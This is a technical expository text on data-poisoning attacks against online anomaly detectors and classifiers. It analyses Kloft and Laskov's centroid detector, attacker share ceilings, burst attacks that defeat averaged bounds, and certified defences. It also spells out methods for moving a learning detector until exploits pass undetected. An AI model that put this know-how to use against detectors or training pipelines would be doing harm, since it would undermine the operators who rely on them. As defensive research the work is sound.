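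For example, suppose the detector's radius is 1, and 80% of benign values are at 0, 10% at −0.9 and 10% at +0.9. At first the detector accepts all of them. Once the centre has moved past 0.1, it rejects the values at −0.9, and the accepted benign values no longer average 0. An attacker with a 20% share could move the centre only to 0.25 if the detector kept accepting every benign value, but he can move it to 0.38 because the detector rejects those at −0.9.

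With half of the stream, the attacker would have moved the centre only to 1. Instead the centre passes 1, the values at 0 also fall outside the ball, and almost no accepted honest traffic is left to pull the centre back. Once the centre passes 1.9, the detector rejects all honest traffic, so the attacker supplies every point it learns from and can move the centre without limit.

The remedy that Kloft and Laskov propose is to limit the false alarm rate, which is the share of benign points that the detector rejects. If it rises above a limit $\alpha$, the detector returns to the original centre and the attack has failed. In the Kloft and Laskov preprint, it also stops learning for a while. As long as the rate stays within the limit, the expected displacement is at most

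$$\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

The proof adjusts both the pull and the push in the earlier balance. At least a share $1-\alpha$ of benign points are still accepted, so the pull is at least $(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)D$. The rejected benign points may all lie behind the original centre, by at most one radius, so removing them can raise the contribution of the accepted benign points from 0 to at most $\alpha$. This adds at most $(1-\nu)\alpha$ to the push. Setting the new push equal to the new pull gives the bound.

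With $\rho$ attack points per benign point, the same bound is $(\rho+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$. A false alarm limit of 1% therefore raises the bound slightly more than adding one attack point for every 100 benign ones would. When $\alpha$ is 0, the bound returns to $\nu/(1-\nu)$. For $\nu=0.05$, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.01 increases the bound by a fifth, from 0.053 to about 0.063. In the example above, where the attacker's share is 20% and the defender rejects 10% of benign points, the bound is 0.39 and the centre reaches 0.38, so the bound can't be improved much in general.

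The detector has to stop learning at the limit because the proof requires a minimum supply of honest points. If the detector only raised an alarm and kept learning, each step the attacker made could exclude more honest data and make the next step easier, as in the example with half of the stream.

Kloft and Laskov also assume that the benign data are symmetric along the line to the target, so that going back to the original centre doesn't help the attacker on average. They consider only an attacker who takes the largest possible step every time, not one who takes smaller steps to avoid triggering the limit. An attacker with a different goal might trigger it deliberately, since a detector that has stopped learning can't adapt to legitimate changes.

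### Choosing the limit in practice

Chance alone will keep switching learning off if the limit is too low, while the attack can succeed before the detector reacts if it is too high. To find a workable value, Kloft and Laskov used the web requests from their earlier experiment. They computed the centre from 1,000 benign requests and chose a radius that should give 0.1% false alarms. They then fed the detector a mixture of benign requests and attack points, varied the attacker's share, and checked another 500 benign requests for false alarms after each step.

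They judged a limit of 0.5% reasonable, based on the highest rates in ten runs of 10,000 steps. The estimate is rough because 0.5% of 500 requests is only two or three.

An operator also needs enough honest traffic to measure the false alarm rate reliably. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and training the detector on it only after checking the rate. A shorter delay would be enough on a busy site. The check requires someone to tell false alarms from real ones, because the limit concerns honest requests and the detector's alarms include genuine attacks.

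### How much traffic real exploits would require

Kloft and Laskov used the distances between the 20 exploits and the ball to calculate the smallest share of traffic an attacker would need to control to bring each exploit inside the ball. They averaged the results over ten random draws of benign requests.

| Exploit | Distance outside the ball (radii) | Critical share |
|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow (closest) | 0.058 | 5.5% |
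| PHP Include | 0.097 | 8.8% |
| IIS 5.0 printer | 0.161 | 13.8% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV (farthest) | 0.179 | 15.2% |

Fifteen of the twenty critical shares lie between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five are below 10%. Kloft and Laskov (2010) summarise the range as 5–15% in the shorter conference paper, *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, and note that reaching it could be a major obstacle on sites with a lot of traffic. In the journal version, they argue that the cost of doing so on such sites would probably be exorbitant.

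The critical shares are calculated from the distances with the formula $D/(1+D)$, where the distance $D$ is the number of attack requests needed per honest request. Against a server with a million honest requests a day, the closest exploit would take about 58,000 attack requests a day and the farthest about 179,000. On a site with 1,000 honest requests a day, 58 would be enough for the closest exploit. An attacker can choose the closest exploit, provided the server runs the software it targets.

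To test the formula, Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on the average-out detector with the farthest and the closest exploit. With the farthest exploit, the attack failed when the attacker had 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%. With the closest, it failed at 4.5% and succeeded at 6%. The predicted critical shares, 15.2% and 5.5%, fall within these ranges, and Kloft and Laskov call the bounds surprisingly tight.

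The critical shares don't account for rejected honest points. If the calculation allows for a false alarm limit of 0.5%, an attacker might need only 14.8% of the traffic for the farthest exploit and 5.0% for the closest. These values also lie inside the intervals, so the experiment can't show which calculation is more accurate. An operator who wants a safe threshold should use the lower values.

The exploits lie so close to the ball that the experiments also give little evidence about attacks that need to move the centre by a radius or more. Moving it that far would make the detector reject many honest points, unless the false alarm limit stopped the attack first.

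### The same ceiling with unlimited memory

Kloft and Laskov derive the ceiling only for a fixed window. If the detector never forgets, an arrival has weight $1/(n+i)$ instead of $1/n$, but push and pull still balance at the same point:

$$E(D_i)=E(D_{i-1})+\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\,E(D_{i-1})}{n+i}.$$

The $i$-th arrival multiplies the remaining distance to the ceiling by $1-(1-\nu)/(n+i)$. Multiplying these factors together leaves, to a close approximation, a fraction $(n/(n+i))^{1-\nu}$ of the original distance after $i$ arrivals. Hence

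$$E(D_i)\approx\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(\frac{n}{n+i}\right)^{1-\nu}\right].$$

As $\nu$ approaches 1, this becomes the logarithmic bound for an attacker with full control.

Unlimited memory delays the attack greatly, but only in its later stages. With 1,000 clean points and a share of 5%, the attacker reaches half of the ceiling after about 1,070 arrivals, compared with 730 under average-out. Reaching 99% of the ceiling takes about 126,000 arrivals, compared with 4,850. In general, progress that takes $t$ windows' worth of arrivals under average-out takes about $e^t-1$ times the initial data under unlimited memory. An attacker who needs to get close to the ceiling may therefore give up or attract attention before getting there, but he needs the same share of the stream in both cases.

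The ceiling also holds for oldest-out and random-out. Under these rules, what the detector forgets does not depend on where the new point lies, so the attacker's share of the stored arrivals is still $\nu$ on average. Each of his points was at most one radius ahead of the centre when it arrived. If the expected displacement has never been above $\nu/(1-\nu)$, a stored arrival therefore lies on average at most

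$$\nu\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}+1\right)=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

radii from the original centre, and the mean of such points can't lie further out. Under oldest-out the attacker just gets there sooner. With a share of 5%, he is 97% of the way to the ceiling after one window's worth of arrivals, compared with 61% under average-out. The argument also works when the detector learns in batches, so retraining less often slows the attack without lowering the ceiling.

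Nearest-out is an exception. Kloft and Laskov leave it out of this analysis because it differs from average-out only by a constant factor, but they observed that difference for an attacker with full control. If all benign values lie very close to 0, a new benign point replaces another stored point near 0 and never pushes out the attacker's points further ahead. His gains are therefore permanent, and given enough time, even a tiny share lets him move the centre past any ceiling of this kind. Limiting his share would not stop him, although the false alarm limit still would once benign points began to fall outside the ball.

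For unlimited memory and average-out, with honest points always accepted, the four cases are:

| | Unlimited memory | Fixed window (average-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker supplies all $M$ new points | at most $\ln(1+M/n)$, no ceiling | $M/n$, no ceiling |
| Attacker supplies a share $\nu$ of $i$ arrivals | about $\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(\frac{n}{n+i}\right)^{1-\nu}\right]$ on average, ceiling $\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$ | $\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]$ on average, ceiling $\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$ |

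## Worst-case and expected-behaviour analyses compared

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the detector's centre by at most 0.053 radii on average. Kloft and Laskov conclude that an attack that needs to move it further fails "even with infinite effort" (the inequality they print is reversed). But this limit applies to an average over random outcomes, and in some runs the centre moves further. How much protection the limit gives depends on what is included in the average.

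### What a bound can maximise or average over

Four things determine how far the centre has moved at a given moment:

- the attacker's strategy, meaning where he puts each of his points
- the positions he gets in the stream, meaning which arrivals are his
- the benign data that happen to arrive
- the learner's own randomness, such as which stored point random-out discards.

For each of these four, a proof can assume the worst possibility or average over all the possibilities. A worst-case bound assumes the worst for all four. An expected-behaviour bound also assumes that the attacker uses the best possible strategy, but averages over at least one of the other three.

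| Bound | Strategy | Positions | Benign data | Learner's randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length bounds, $M/n$ and $\ln(1+M/n)$ | worst case | all his | none arrive | none |
| Random-out, $M/n$ on average | worst case | all his | none arrive | average |
| Share ceiling, $\nu/(1-\nu)$ | worst case | average | average | none under average-out |

The length bounds are deterministic, but the random-out result is an average over the random choice of removed points, as Kloft and Laskov's preprint specifies. A worst-case version would have to assume that the detector always happens to discard the point furthest behind.

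The share ceiling combines worst-case and expected-behaviour analysis. It holds for the attacker's best strategy and for every benign distribution that lies inside the original ball and has its mean at the centre, but only on average over the random choice of which arriving points are the attacker's and the random draw of benign points.

Averaging over the positions of the attacker's data is less safe than averaging over the learner's randomness or the benign data, because someone who sends requests to a web server can usually choose when to send them. The operator controls the learner's randomness, so an attacker who can't predict it can't exploit it. Honest users choose the benign data and have no reason to help the attacker.

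### The spread around the average

The centre's average displacement is a poor guide to how often it moves far enough for an exploit to succeed. The farthest exploit in the web experiment needed a displacement of 0.179. The average would still be 0.053 if the centre were at 0.179 for 89% of the time and at −1 for the rest.

To rule this out, Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. In the journal version,

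$$\operatorname{Var}(D_i)\;\le\;\gamma_i\left(\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\right)^2+\delta_n ,$$

where

$$a_i=\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^i,\qquad b_i=\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\Bigl(2-\frac1n\Bigr)\right)^i,$$

$$\gamma_i=a_i-b_i,\qquad \delta_n=\frac{\nu^2+1-b_i}{(2n-1)(1-\nu)^2}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the fraction of the distance to the ceiling that the attacker has left after $i$ arrivals, and $b_i$ is almost exactly its square. So $\gamma_i$ starts at zero, peaks at about 1/4 when the attacker is halfway to the ceiling, and becomes negligible only after several windows' worth of arrivals. The other term, $\delta_n$, shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

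Kloft and Laskov state that the variance vanishes as $i$ and $n$ both go to infinity, but their bound implies this only if $i$ grows faster than $n$. If the attack is always halfway to the ceiling, the first term of the bound stays the same however large the window is, and the bound allows a standard deviation of half the ceiling. This is a weakness of the proof, which substitutes the latest expected displacement for all the earlier, smaller ones. Without that substitution, the same recursion gives a variance of order $1/n$ at every stage of the attack, so a large window is enough to make the variance small.

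Chebyshev's inequality turns a variance into a probability: a quantity lies at least $t$ away from its mean with probability at most $\operatorname{Var}/t^2$. Take a share of 5%, a window of 1,000 and a moment after 10,000 arrivals. The first term is then negligible and the variance is at most 0.00056, a standard deviation of 0.024. The farthest exploit needs 0.126 more than the average, so

$$P(D_i\ge 0.179)\;\le\;\frac{0.00056}{0.126^2}\;\approx\;3.5\%.$$

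Most of this variance comes from the benign data, not the attacker. The bound has to cover benign values split evenly between −1 and +1, which make the centre vary about as much as benign data can. If the benign values vary by only 0.08 radii along the line to the target, as normally distributed data do in 100 dimensions, the recursion gives a standard deviation of 0.0056. Chebyshev's inequality then bounds the probability at 0.2%.

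### The highest point of a long run

These probabilities apply to a single moment chosen in advance, but the attacker can choose when to strike. He knows where the centre is, so he can wait for a lucky streak and send the exploit as soon as the ball covers the target. If the centre later drifts back, that doesn't help the defender. The risk therefore depends on the highest displacement in the whole run, which can be far above the average displacement at any given moment. A guarantee about the long-run average doesn't rule out such a peak either.

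Chebyshev's inequality is too weak to give a useful bound on the risk across all moments together. If the risk at each of 10,000 moments is at most 3.5%, the bounds add up to 350, and a bound above 1 on a probability guarantees nothing.

In the coin-toss model, an attack with infinite effort always succeeds. A run of attack points of any given length has a positive probability, so it will eventually occur in an endless stream and push the centre past any displacement the attacker chooses. The wait may be extremely long. Moving the centre from the 5% ceiling to 0.179 in a single run takes 127 consecutive attack points, and the probability of such a run starting at any given place in the stream is about $10^{-165}$.

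When the target is only just above the ceiling, however, the wait can be short. The closest exploit in the web experiment needed a displacement of 0.058, which requires a share of 5.5% under the formula. Suppose the attacker has only 4.5%, so the ceiling is 0.047, the window is 1,000, and the benign values again vary by 0.08 radii. The standard deviation is then about 0.005, so the target is only two standard deviations above the average. If the displacement is modelled as a random walk that is constantly pulled back to its mean, the centre first reaches 0.058 after an average of roughly 14,000 arrivals, some 600 of them the attacker's.

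Kloft and Laskov simulated this exploit with an attacker's share of 4.5%, and the attack failed. But the simulation covered only ten windows' worth of arrivals and used real requests, whose spread may well differ from the 0.08 assumed here. This result is therefore weak evidence that a share just below the critical value is safe for months.

This wait depends heavily on the window size, although the ceiling doesn't. With a window of 10,000 instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives a wait on the order of a trillion arrivals. If coin tosses really do decide which arrivals are attack points, a large window therefore makes the ceiling close to a worst-case limit. However, the detector with the larger window adapts ten times more slowly.

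### Attack points that arrive together

A much larger problem is that the attacker may choose the positions of the attack points. Consider a stream of 100,000 points, of which 5,000 are attack points, and a detector with the average-out rule and a window of 1,000. If coin tosses place the attack points, the expected displacement never exceeds 0.053 radii. If all 5,000 arrive together, no benign point comes between them to pull the centre back, and the centre moves by the full length bound of $5{,}000/1{,}000$, or 5 radii.

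The attacker's share of the stream is 5% in both cases. Under the coin-toss model, the burst has a probability of about $10^{-6500}$ at any given place, but anyone who controls a few hundred machines can produce it on purpose.

If the detector accepted every honest point, which is the assumption behind the share ceiling, about 4,600 honest arrivals would bring the centre back to 0.053. With a real acceptance test, the centre never returns because the detector rejects all honest points. They lie between −1 and 1 along the line to the target, while the ball now extends from 4 to 6 radii. The false alarm limit would stop such a burst only if the operator kept testing the moving ball on stored honest requests, since no new ones arrive during the burst.

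For a detector with unlimited memory, the damage depends on when the burst comes. If the detector starts with 1,000 clean points, an immediate burst moves the centre by 1.79 radii, while the same burst after 95,000 benign points moves it by only 0.05 radii.

### A limit in every window

The obvious remedy is to limit the attacker's share in every short stretch of the stream as well as overall. Suppose at most a share $\nu$ of any $w$ consecutive arrivals are attack points, and the attacker chooses their positions in advance. The bound now covers the worst-case choice of positions but still averages over the benign data. Assume again that the detector uses average-out and accepts all benign points.

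Each attack point adds $1/n$ to the expected displacement, and each benign point multiplies it by $1-1/n$. Within a stretch of $w$ arrivals, the attacker does best to put his points last, because any benign point that follows them shrinks what they have gained. If the expected displacement is $D$ at the start of the stretch, it is therefore at most about

$$D\,e^{-(1-\nu)w/n}+\frac{\nu w}{n}$$

at the end. Repeating the step shows that the expected displacement can never exceed the value at which the two effects balance:

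$$D_{\max}\approx\frac{\nu w/n}{1-e^{-(1-\nu)w/n}} .$$

An attacker who sends one burst in every $w$ arrivals gets as close to this value as he likes. For very small $w$, the formula gives the share ceiling, $\nu/(1-\nu)$. For large $w$, it gives $\nu w/n$, which is the length bound for the $\nu w$ points in a single burst. With a 5% limit and a window of 1,000:

| Stretch over which the 5% limit applies | Attack points allowed in it | Largest expected displacement |
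|---|---|---|
| 100 arrivals | 5 | 0.055 |
| 1,000 arrivals | 50 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 arrivals | 500 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 arrivals | 5,000 | 5.0 |

A limit over a stretch as long as the detector's window therefore keeps most of the protection expected under the coin-toss model. If the stretch is much longer than the window, the attacker's power grows almost in proportion to the stretch's length. A 5% limit on the share of training data that outsiders supply means very little unless the operator also specifies the period over which it applies.

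The limit must apply to any $w$ consecutive arrivals. A quota that resets after each block of 1,000 arrivals is weaker, because the attacker can use one quota at the end of a block and another at the start of the next. If he has also ended every earlier block with a burst, his expected displacement peaks at 0.13 instead of 0.08.

Under oldest-out, a limit over exactly $n$ arrivals works even better. The detector then never holds more than $\nu n$ attack points, so by the argument that gave this rule's ceiling, the expected displacement stays below 0.053 however the attacker arranges his points. Without such a limit, oldest-out does worse than average-out, since the burst of 5,000 would move the centre nearly 10 radii.

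An attacker who watches the stream can do somewhat better than these figures by waiting until honest traffic has moved the centre forward by chance before sending a burst. The peak he can reach is the calculated one plus that chance movement.

### How pessimistic a bound should be

The limit on the attacker's share does not meet Kloft and Laskov's own standard, that security is about what may happen. The burst makes this a practical objection, because an attacker would try to create exactly the situation in which the averaged bound fails.

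Assuming the worst about the benign data as well as the attacker makes the analysis too pessimistic. If every honest point lay at +1, the bound for a 5% limit in every 1,000 arrivals would rise from 0.082 to 1.082, and with no attacker it would still be 1. By that measure, the detector fails against all 20 exploits even without poisoning. The bound is correct, but it covers a case in which honest users act as if they were colluding, and an operator can't use it to decide whether halving the attacker's share is worthwhile.

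The same question arises about the attacker's knowledge. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which concerns a common type of classifier, assumes that the attacker knows the victim's training data. The paper calls this assumption generally unrealistic but keeps it because the analysis is worst-case, and notes that a real attacker could use a substitute set drawn from the same distribution. That is a good reason to keep the assumption, since real attackers can carry out something close to the assumed attack. The assumption that honest users are all at the edge of the ball has no similar justification.

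It seems reasonable to average over what the attacker can't influence and assume the worst about the rest. For a web server, this means averaging over the honest requests but assuming the worst about the positions, unless the system prevents the attacker from choosing them.

Rate limits can partly enforce a cap on the attacker's share. Kloft and Laskov call a limited share a natural assumption in security, because an attacker may find it hard to exceed a certain amount of honest traffic. But a rate limit usually caps the number of requests, and the share also depends on how many honest requests arrive. An attacker held to 50 requests an hour has 5% of the traffic when 950 honest requests arrive in that hour, and half of it at night when only 50 do. A limit for each address also does little against someone with thousands of addresses. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov add that limiting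 the traffic rate is too passive to suffice by itself, and combine it with a limit on false alarms.

Random sampling of contributions comes closer to the coin-toss model. Suppose the learner picks a registered contributor at random before each update and learns from one of that person's points. An attacker with 5% of the accounts then has a 5% chance of filling each position, regardless of when he sends his data. The system's design therefore makes the model's assumption about positions true, as long as the attacker can't register more accounts.

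A detector that has to take requests as they come, but already holds new data back to check for false alarms, can instead learn from the stored data in random order, so that a burst no longer stays together. How much this helps depends on the size of the store. With all 100,000 points in one store, the expected displacement would be back to about 0.053. With stores of 10,000, the whole burst could fall into one store and make up half of it, for which the ceiling is 1, still much less than 5. The attacker also has to send the points before knowing where the centre will be when the detector reaches them.

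Learning from a random selection of requests in their original order is less effective. If the detector keeps one request in 20, the burst of 5,000 becomes about 250 consecutive attack points and moves the centre by 0.25 radii. A window of 20,000 without sampling would have the same effect and make the detector equally slow to adapt.

Even the proof for the average over benign data assumes that honest points are drawn independently around the original centre throughout the attack. This assumption can fail because honest traffic changes, which is why the detector keeps learning. If honest traffic drifts towards the target, the centre moves with it, leaving the attacker less distance to cover.

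## Guarantees against attackers who adapt while training runs

Kloft and Laskov's attacker watches the centre move and puts each new point on the edge of the current ball. Most certified defences instead assume an attacker who corrupts the data set once, before training starts. How much weaker this second attacker is depends on how well he can predict the training run. If he knows all the data, their order, the starting model and the learner's random choices, he can simulate the run and plan every corruption in advance. Watching the run helps an attacker only when he can't predict some part of it, such as the honest data still to come.

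For example, suppose an estimate starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each new point. First an honest point arrives, at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and then an attack point, which must lie between −1 and 1. The true mean is 0, and the attacker wants the largest possible squared error. If he sees the honest point first, he repeats its value, so the estimate always ends 0.75 from 0 and the squared error is 0.56. If he must commit to +1 in advance, the estimate ends at 0.75 or 0.25, and the squared error averages 0.31.

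Watching doesn't help an attacker who only wants to push the estimate upwards. His best point is +1 whatever the honest point was, so the average shift is 0.5 whether or not he watches. The value of adapting therefore depends on the attacker's goal as well as on how much he can predict.

### Online poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat the attacker as someone steering a system that chance keeps disturbing. An honest point arrives at each step, and he may change it before the learner sees it. Their formulation has three parts:

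- The state is the current model together with the honest point that has just arrived.
- The action is the point that the attacker passes on to the learner.
- The cost is a weighted sum of how far the model is from what he wants and how much he changed the point. Costs further in the future count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ per step.

This is a form of replacement with a penalty for each change instead of a limit on how many points can change, so the attacker may alter every point if he accepts the penalties.

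The attacker knows the learner's update rule, so he can calculate how any action will change the model. But he must predict the honest data, because he knows neither the future points nor their distribution. He estimates the distribution from the points he has seen and uses it to plan many steps ahead. He carries out only the first step, then plans again. This method is called model predictive control.

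Zhang and colleagues also bound what this ignorance costs him. Let $\delta$ be the total absolute difference between his estimated distribution and the true one, and let $C$ be the highest possible cost of one step. Compared with an attacker who knows the true distribution, he pays at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,C\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

more. With the value $\gamma=0.99$ from their experiments, this is $9{,}900\,C\delta$, while the total cost of any attack is at most $100\,C$. The bound is therefore informative only if $\delta$ is below about 0.01. For honest data with 100 possible values, their sample-size formula requires about 1.4 million observations to guarantee that with 95% confidence.

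In the experiments, attackers did well with far less. In one experiment, the learner tracks the centres of two clusters at −1 and +1, and the attacker wants to move them to −3 and +3. Over 500 steps, the cost was 3,643 with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker who minimises only the immediate cost, 1,265 for an attacker who plans ahead, and 1,256 for a clairvoyant attacker who knows the whole stream. The planner made large, high-cost changes early to bring the centres near their targets, then kept them there with small changes. The planner was also tested on ten real data sets, starting with 1,000 earlier observations. It matched the clairvoyant attacker on all seven data sets where it could look 80 steps ahead, and did worse on the three where limited computing time restricted it to 20 steps.

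Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023) found in *Attacks on Online Learners* that a greedy attacker can do nearly as well as a clairvoyant one. Their attacker changes labels instead of inputs, and he weights the harm at the next step by a factor tuned on simulated runs. A high weight stands in for the later benefits of moving the model now, so he doesn't need to plan a whole sequence. The greedy attacker in the earlier study therefore did poorly because of how he valued the future, and his results don't show that attacks require heavy computation.

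They also found that, for a linear model trained on very large batches, the weights settle at a fraction $d=1/(1+c)$ of the way from the honest model to the attacker's target, where $c$ is the attacker's penalty for changing labels. If the target is the honest model with every sign reversed, the weights end up as $1-2d$ times the honest ones. A linear classifier's decisions depend only on the direction of its weights, so accuracy drops from 100% to zero as $d$ passes one half, which happens at $c=1$. With smaller batches, the greedy attacker moves the weights further at the same penalty, because he can tailor each change to the input that has just arrived. At $c=1$, the average weights settle 55% of the way to his target with batches of ten and 75% of the way with single points.

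### Semi-online and fully online attackers

An earlier paper, *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018), calls an attack semi-online if only the harm to the final model counts, and fully online if the harm is added up over every model produced during training. In both settings, the attacker knows the whole data stream in advance and can change up to $K$ points anywhere in it.

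The learner is a linear classifier that takes a small step after each example. Attacks that took the order of the data into account did more damage than an attack designed for a fixed data set, with its points inserted at random positions. When the learner's step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, the semi-online attacks concentrated on the end of the stream. When it shrank fast, they concentrated on the start, because later points could hardly move the model. Fully online attacks also tended to start early, since a model that goes wrong early does harm for longer.

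*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) changed both attackers so that they add points instead of rewriting them. The semi-online attacker adds up to $K$ points anywhere and still knows the entire stream. The fully online attacker knows only the past, so it alone has to adapt to data it could not foresee. It can add points only at positions fixed in advance, and it wants high loss on the clean examples throughout.

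The learner in this study filters each example before learning from it. Wang and colleagues sort filters into three regimes by how well they stop the semi-online attacker from reaching a chosen target model:

- In the easy regime, a simple attack gets close to the target quickly. The number of points grows only with the logarithm of the required precision.
- In the hard regime, no attack reaches the target with any number of points.
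- In the intermediate regime, the result ranges from impossible to fast, depending on the details.

An accepted example with input $x$ and label $y$ (+1 or −1) moves the weights by a positive multiple of $yx$. If the filter accepts arbitrarily short vectors $yx$ in the direction of the target, the attacker can approach the target in steps of any size he needs. But if the filter accepts only examples for which the first coordinate of $yx$ is at least 0.5, every update raises the first weight, so no sequence of examples can reach a target whose first weight is lower than at the start. This is true however the attacker chooses his examples, even if he adapts during training. The filter protects only against that target, however, and the attacker may still do damage by moving the weights somewhere else.

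A filter that only limits the length of the input is always in the easy regime. Steinhardt and colleagues used two filters, one on the distance from a class centroid and one on position along the line between the centroids. Both can be in the hard regime if they are strict enough. In the experiments, the filter along the line stayed in the hard regime even when it accepted 70% to 80% of the clean examples. Wang and colleagues computed the centroids from clean data that the attacker could not alter.

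An attack that succeeds on the final model may still do little harm over the whole stream. Wang and colleagues prove this with two examples in which the attacker adds one point for every ten clean ones and the filter limits only each point's length. In the first, the inputs are −1 and +1, and the attacker can't make the learner misclassify more than 10% of the clean examples. In the second, there are 10,000 dimensions and each clean example concerns only one of them. The attacker can then, with probability above 99%, make the learner misclassify at least half of the first million clean examples. Between two clean examples about the same dimension, the attacker sends around 1,000 points, each of which can push every dimension slightly the wrong way.

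### A certificate for long-run average loss

The filter results depend on a particular learner and target, whereas Bose and colleagues give a general way to bound the damage from an adaptive attacker. As in the model behind the share ceiling, the attacker supplies each arriving point with probability $\nu$, but here he picks it from a fixed set. He tries to maximize the average loss over an endless run.

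This makes the attack a Markov decision process whose state is the current model $\theta$. The next model depends on the past only through the current model and the attacker's action, so an attacker who remembers the whole run has no advantage over one who looks only at the current model.

Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the loss, let $\theta'$ be the model after the next update, and choose any function $V$ of the model. For every attacker, the long-run average loss is at most

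$$\sup_{\theta,\,a}\Bigl\{E[V(\theta')]-V(\theta)+\ell(\theta)\Bigr\},$$

where $a$ is the attack point. Bose and colleagues prove this by weak duality: the search for the best attack is a maximisation problem, and each $V$ supplies an upper bound from a matching minimisation problem.

The result also follows from adding up single steps. At every step, the loss is at most the bound $B$ plus the current value of $V$, minus its expected value at the next step. Over many steps, all the values of $V$ cancel except the first and the last, and dividing by the number of steps makes those negligible, provided $V$ stays bounded on average. Any test function $V$ therefore gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes the bound useless. For example, with $V=0$, the bound is the highest loss that any model could have.

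In one dimension we can work out the bound for the mean estimator by hand. The update is $\theta'=(1-\eta)\theta+\eta z$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $z$ the new point. Honest points have mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, attack points lie between $-R$ and $R$, and the loss is $\theta^2$. With the test function $V(\theta)=A\theta^2$, the expression to maximise is

$$-\bigl(A\eta(2-\eta)-1\bigr)\theta^2+2A\eta(1-\eta)\nu a\theta+A\eta^2\bigl(\nu a^2+(1-\nu)s^2\bigr).$$

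The attacker's best point is $R$ when $\theta$ is positive and $-R$ when it is negative. The maximum is finite if $A$ is large enough to make the first term negative. Maximising over $\theta$ and then choosing the best $A$ gives

$$\sqrt{\text{average of }\theta^2}\;\le\;\alpha+\sqrt{\alpha^2+\beta},$$

$$\alpha=\frac{(1-\eta)\nu R}{2-\eta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\eta\,\bigl(\nu R^2+(1-\nu)s^2\bigr)}{2-\eta}.$$

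The table shows the root-mean-square error for $\nu=0.05$, $R=1$ and $s=0.08$. An attacker who sends $+1$ every time doesn't adapt, so the error under the best adaptive attack lies between the last two columns.

| Learning rate | No attack | Always +1 | Certified limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0503 | 0.0505 |
| 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.073 | 0.083 |

At a learning rate of 0.001, which corresponds to average-out with a window of 1,000, adapting can raise this error by at most about 0.5%. At a rate of 0.1, the increase could be as much as 14%. A low learning rate averages out most of the chance variation, so the attacker has little to react to.

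### What the method covers

Bose and colleagues' theorem applies to any learner that updates one point at a time, but the bound is useful only if someone can compute it. They compute it for the mean estimator with normally distributed data and for linear classifiers trained on a standard margin-based loss, and they outline an extension to classification with several classes. They leave neural networks to future work.

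For classification, they used pairs of classes from three image collections (MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10) and attacker shares from 1% to 5%. They chose the learning rate and the strength of regularisation, which keeps the weights small, using other pairs, such as the digits 4 and 9 for the test on 1 and 7. Three kinds of attack all caused less loss than the certificate allowed. Any valid certificate guarantees this, so the result mainly checks the calculation. The loss from the best possible attack lies between the loss from the strongest attack tried and the certified limit. They also certified a model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's answers, using ratings from the public HelpSteer data set. This model was also linear, and its inputs were features from a language model that stayed fixed during training.

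For the mean estimator, they propose adding random noise to every update. In a 20-dimensional simulation, they report that noise tuned on 10 distributions clearly reduced the error on 50 others. That result is hard to reconcile with their own certificate, which rises when noise is added because the noise contributes a positive term. Noise also can't help against the strongest attacker. If he sees the honest data, he can calculate where the estimate would be without the noise and send the points he would have sent anyway, so the estimate has the same error as before, plus the noise. Noise might still confuse an attacker who uses a cruder method, but that is a weaker claim than a certificate. Regularisation, their defence for classifiers, doesn't have this problem.

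Like the share ceiling, the certificate doesn't cover bursts or rule out a brief peak in the loss.

### Fixed and moving limits on attack points

The set from which the attacker chooses is fixed in Bose and colleagues' model, whereas the centroid detector's ball follows the centre. The same kind of test function yields the ceiling in both cases. Take the displacement itself as the loss, so $\ell(\theta)=\theta$, and let honest points average 0. If attack points can reach at most $R$ in the attacker's direction, the test function $V(\theta)=\theta/\eta$ gives

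$$(\nu a-\theta)+\theta=\nu a\le\nu R .$$

The current displacement cancels, so the average shift the attacker can cause is at most his share of the data times the reach of the set. Watching the run doesn't help him, because his best point is always the same.

For the moving ball, measure distance in radii, so that attack points reach $\theta+1$. Bose and colleagues don't treat this case, but the step-by-step argument still works when the allowed set depends on the model. With $V(\theta)=\theta/(\eta(1-\nu))$, the expression becomes

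$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)\theta}{1-\nu}+\theta=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu},$$

which is the share ceiling. It is higher than the ceiling for a fixed ball because the best attack point still lies a full radius ahead of the centre, however far the centre has moved.

Like the original proof, this calculation assumes that the detector accepts all honest points. If the ball can move far enough to exclude them, no test function gives a finite limit.

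An operator could get the lower ceiling by testing new points against a frozen copy of the ball while the centre keeps learning. But honest traffic changes, so the operator will eventually have to refresh the copy. If he moves it to the current centre each time the attack levels off, the attacker can reach $\nu$ radii with the first copy, $\nu+\nu^2$ with the second and $\nu+\nu^2+\nu^3$ with the third, and these sums approach $\nu/(1-\nu)$. An attacker with 5% of the stream gains little from the refreshes, but one with 90% reaches 0.9 radii, then 1.71, then 2.44, and eventually close to 9. Freezing the ball therefore protects against an attacker with a large share only if the operator either refreshes it rarely or checks each new centre against data he trusts.

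### Continual training and preference data

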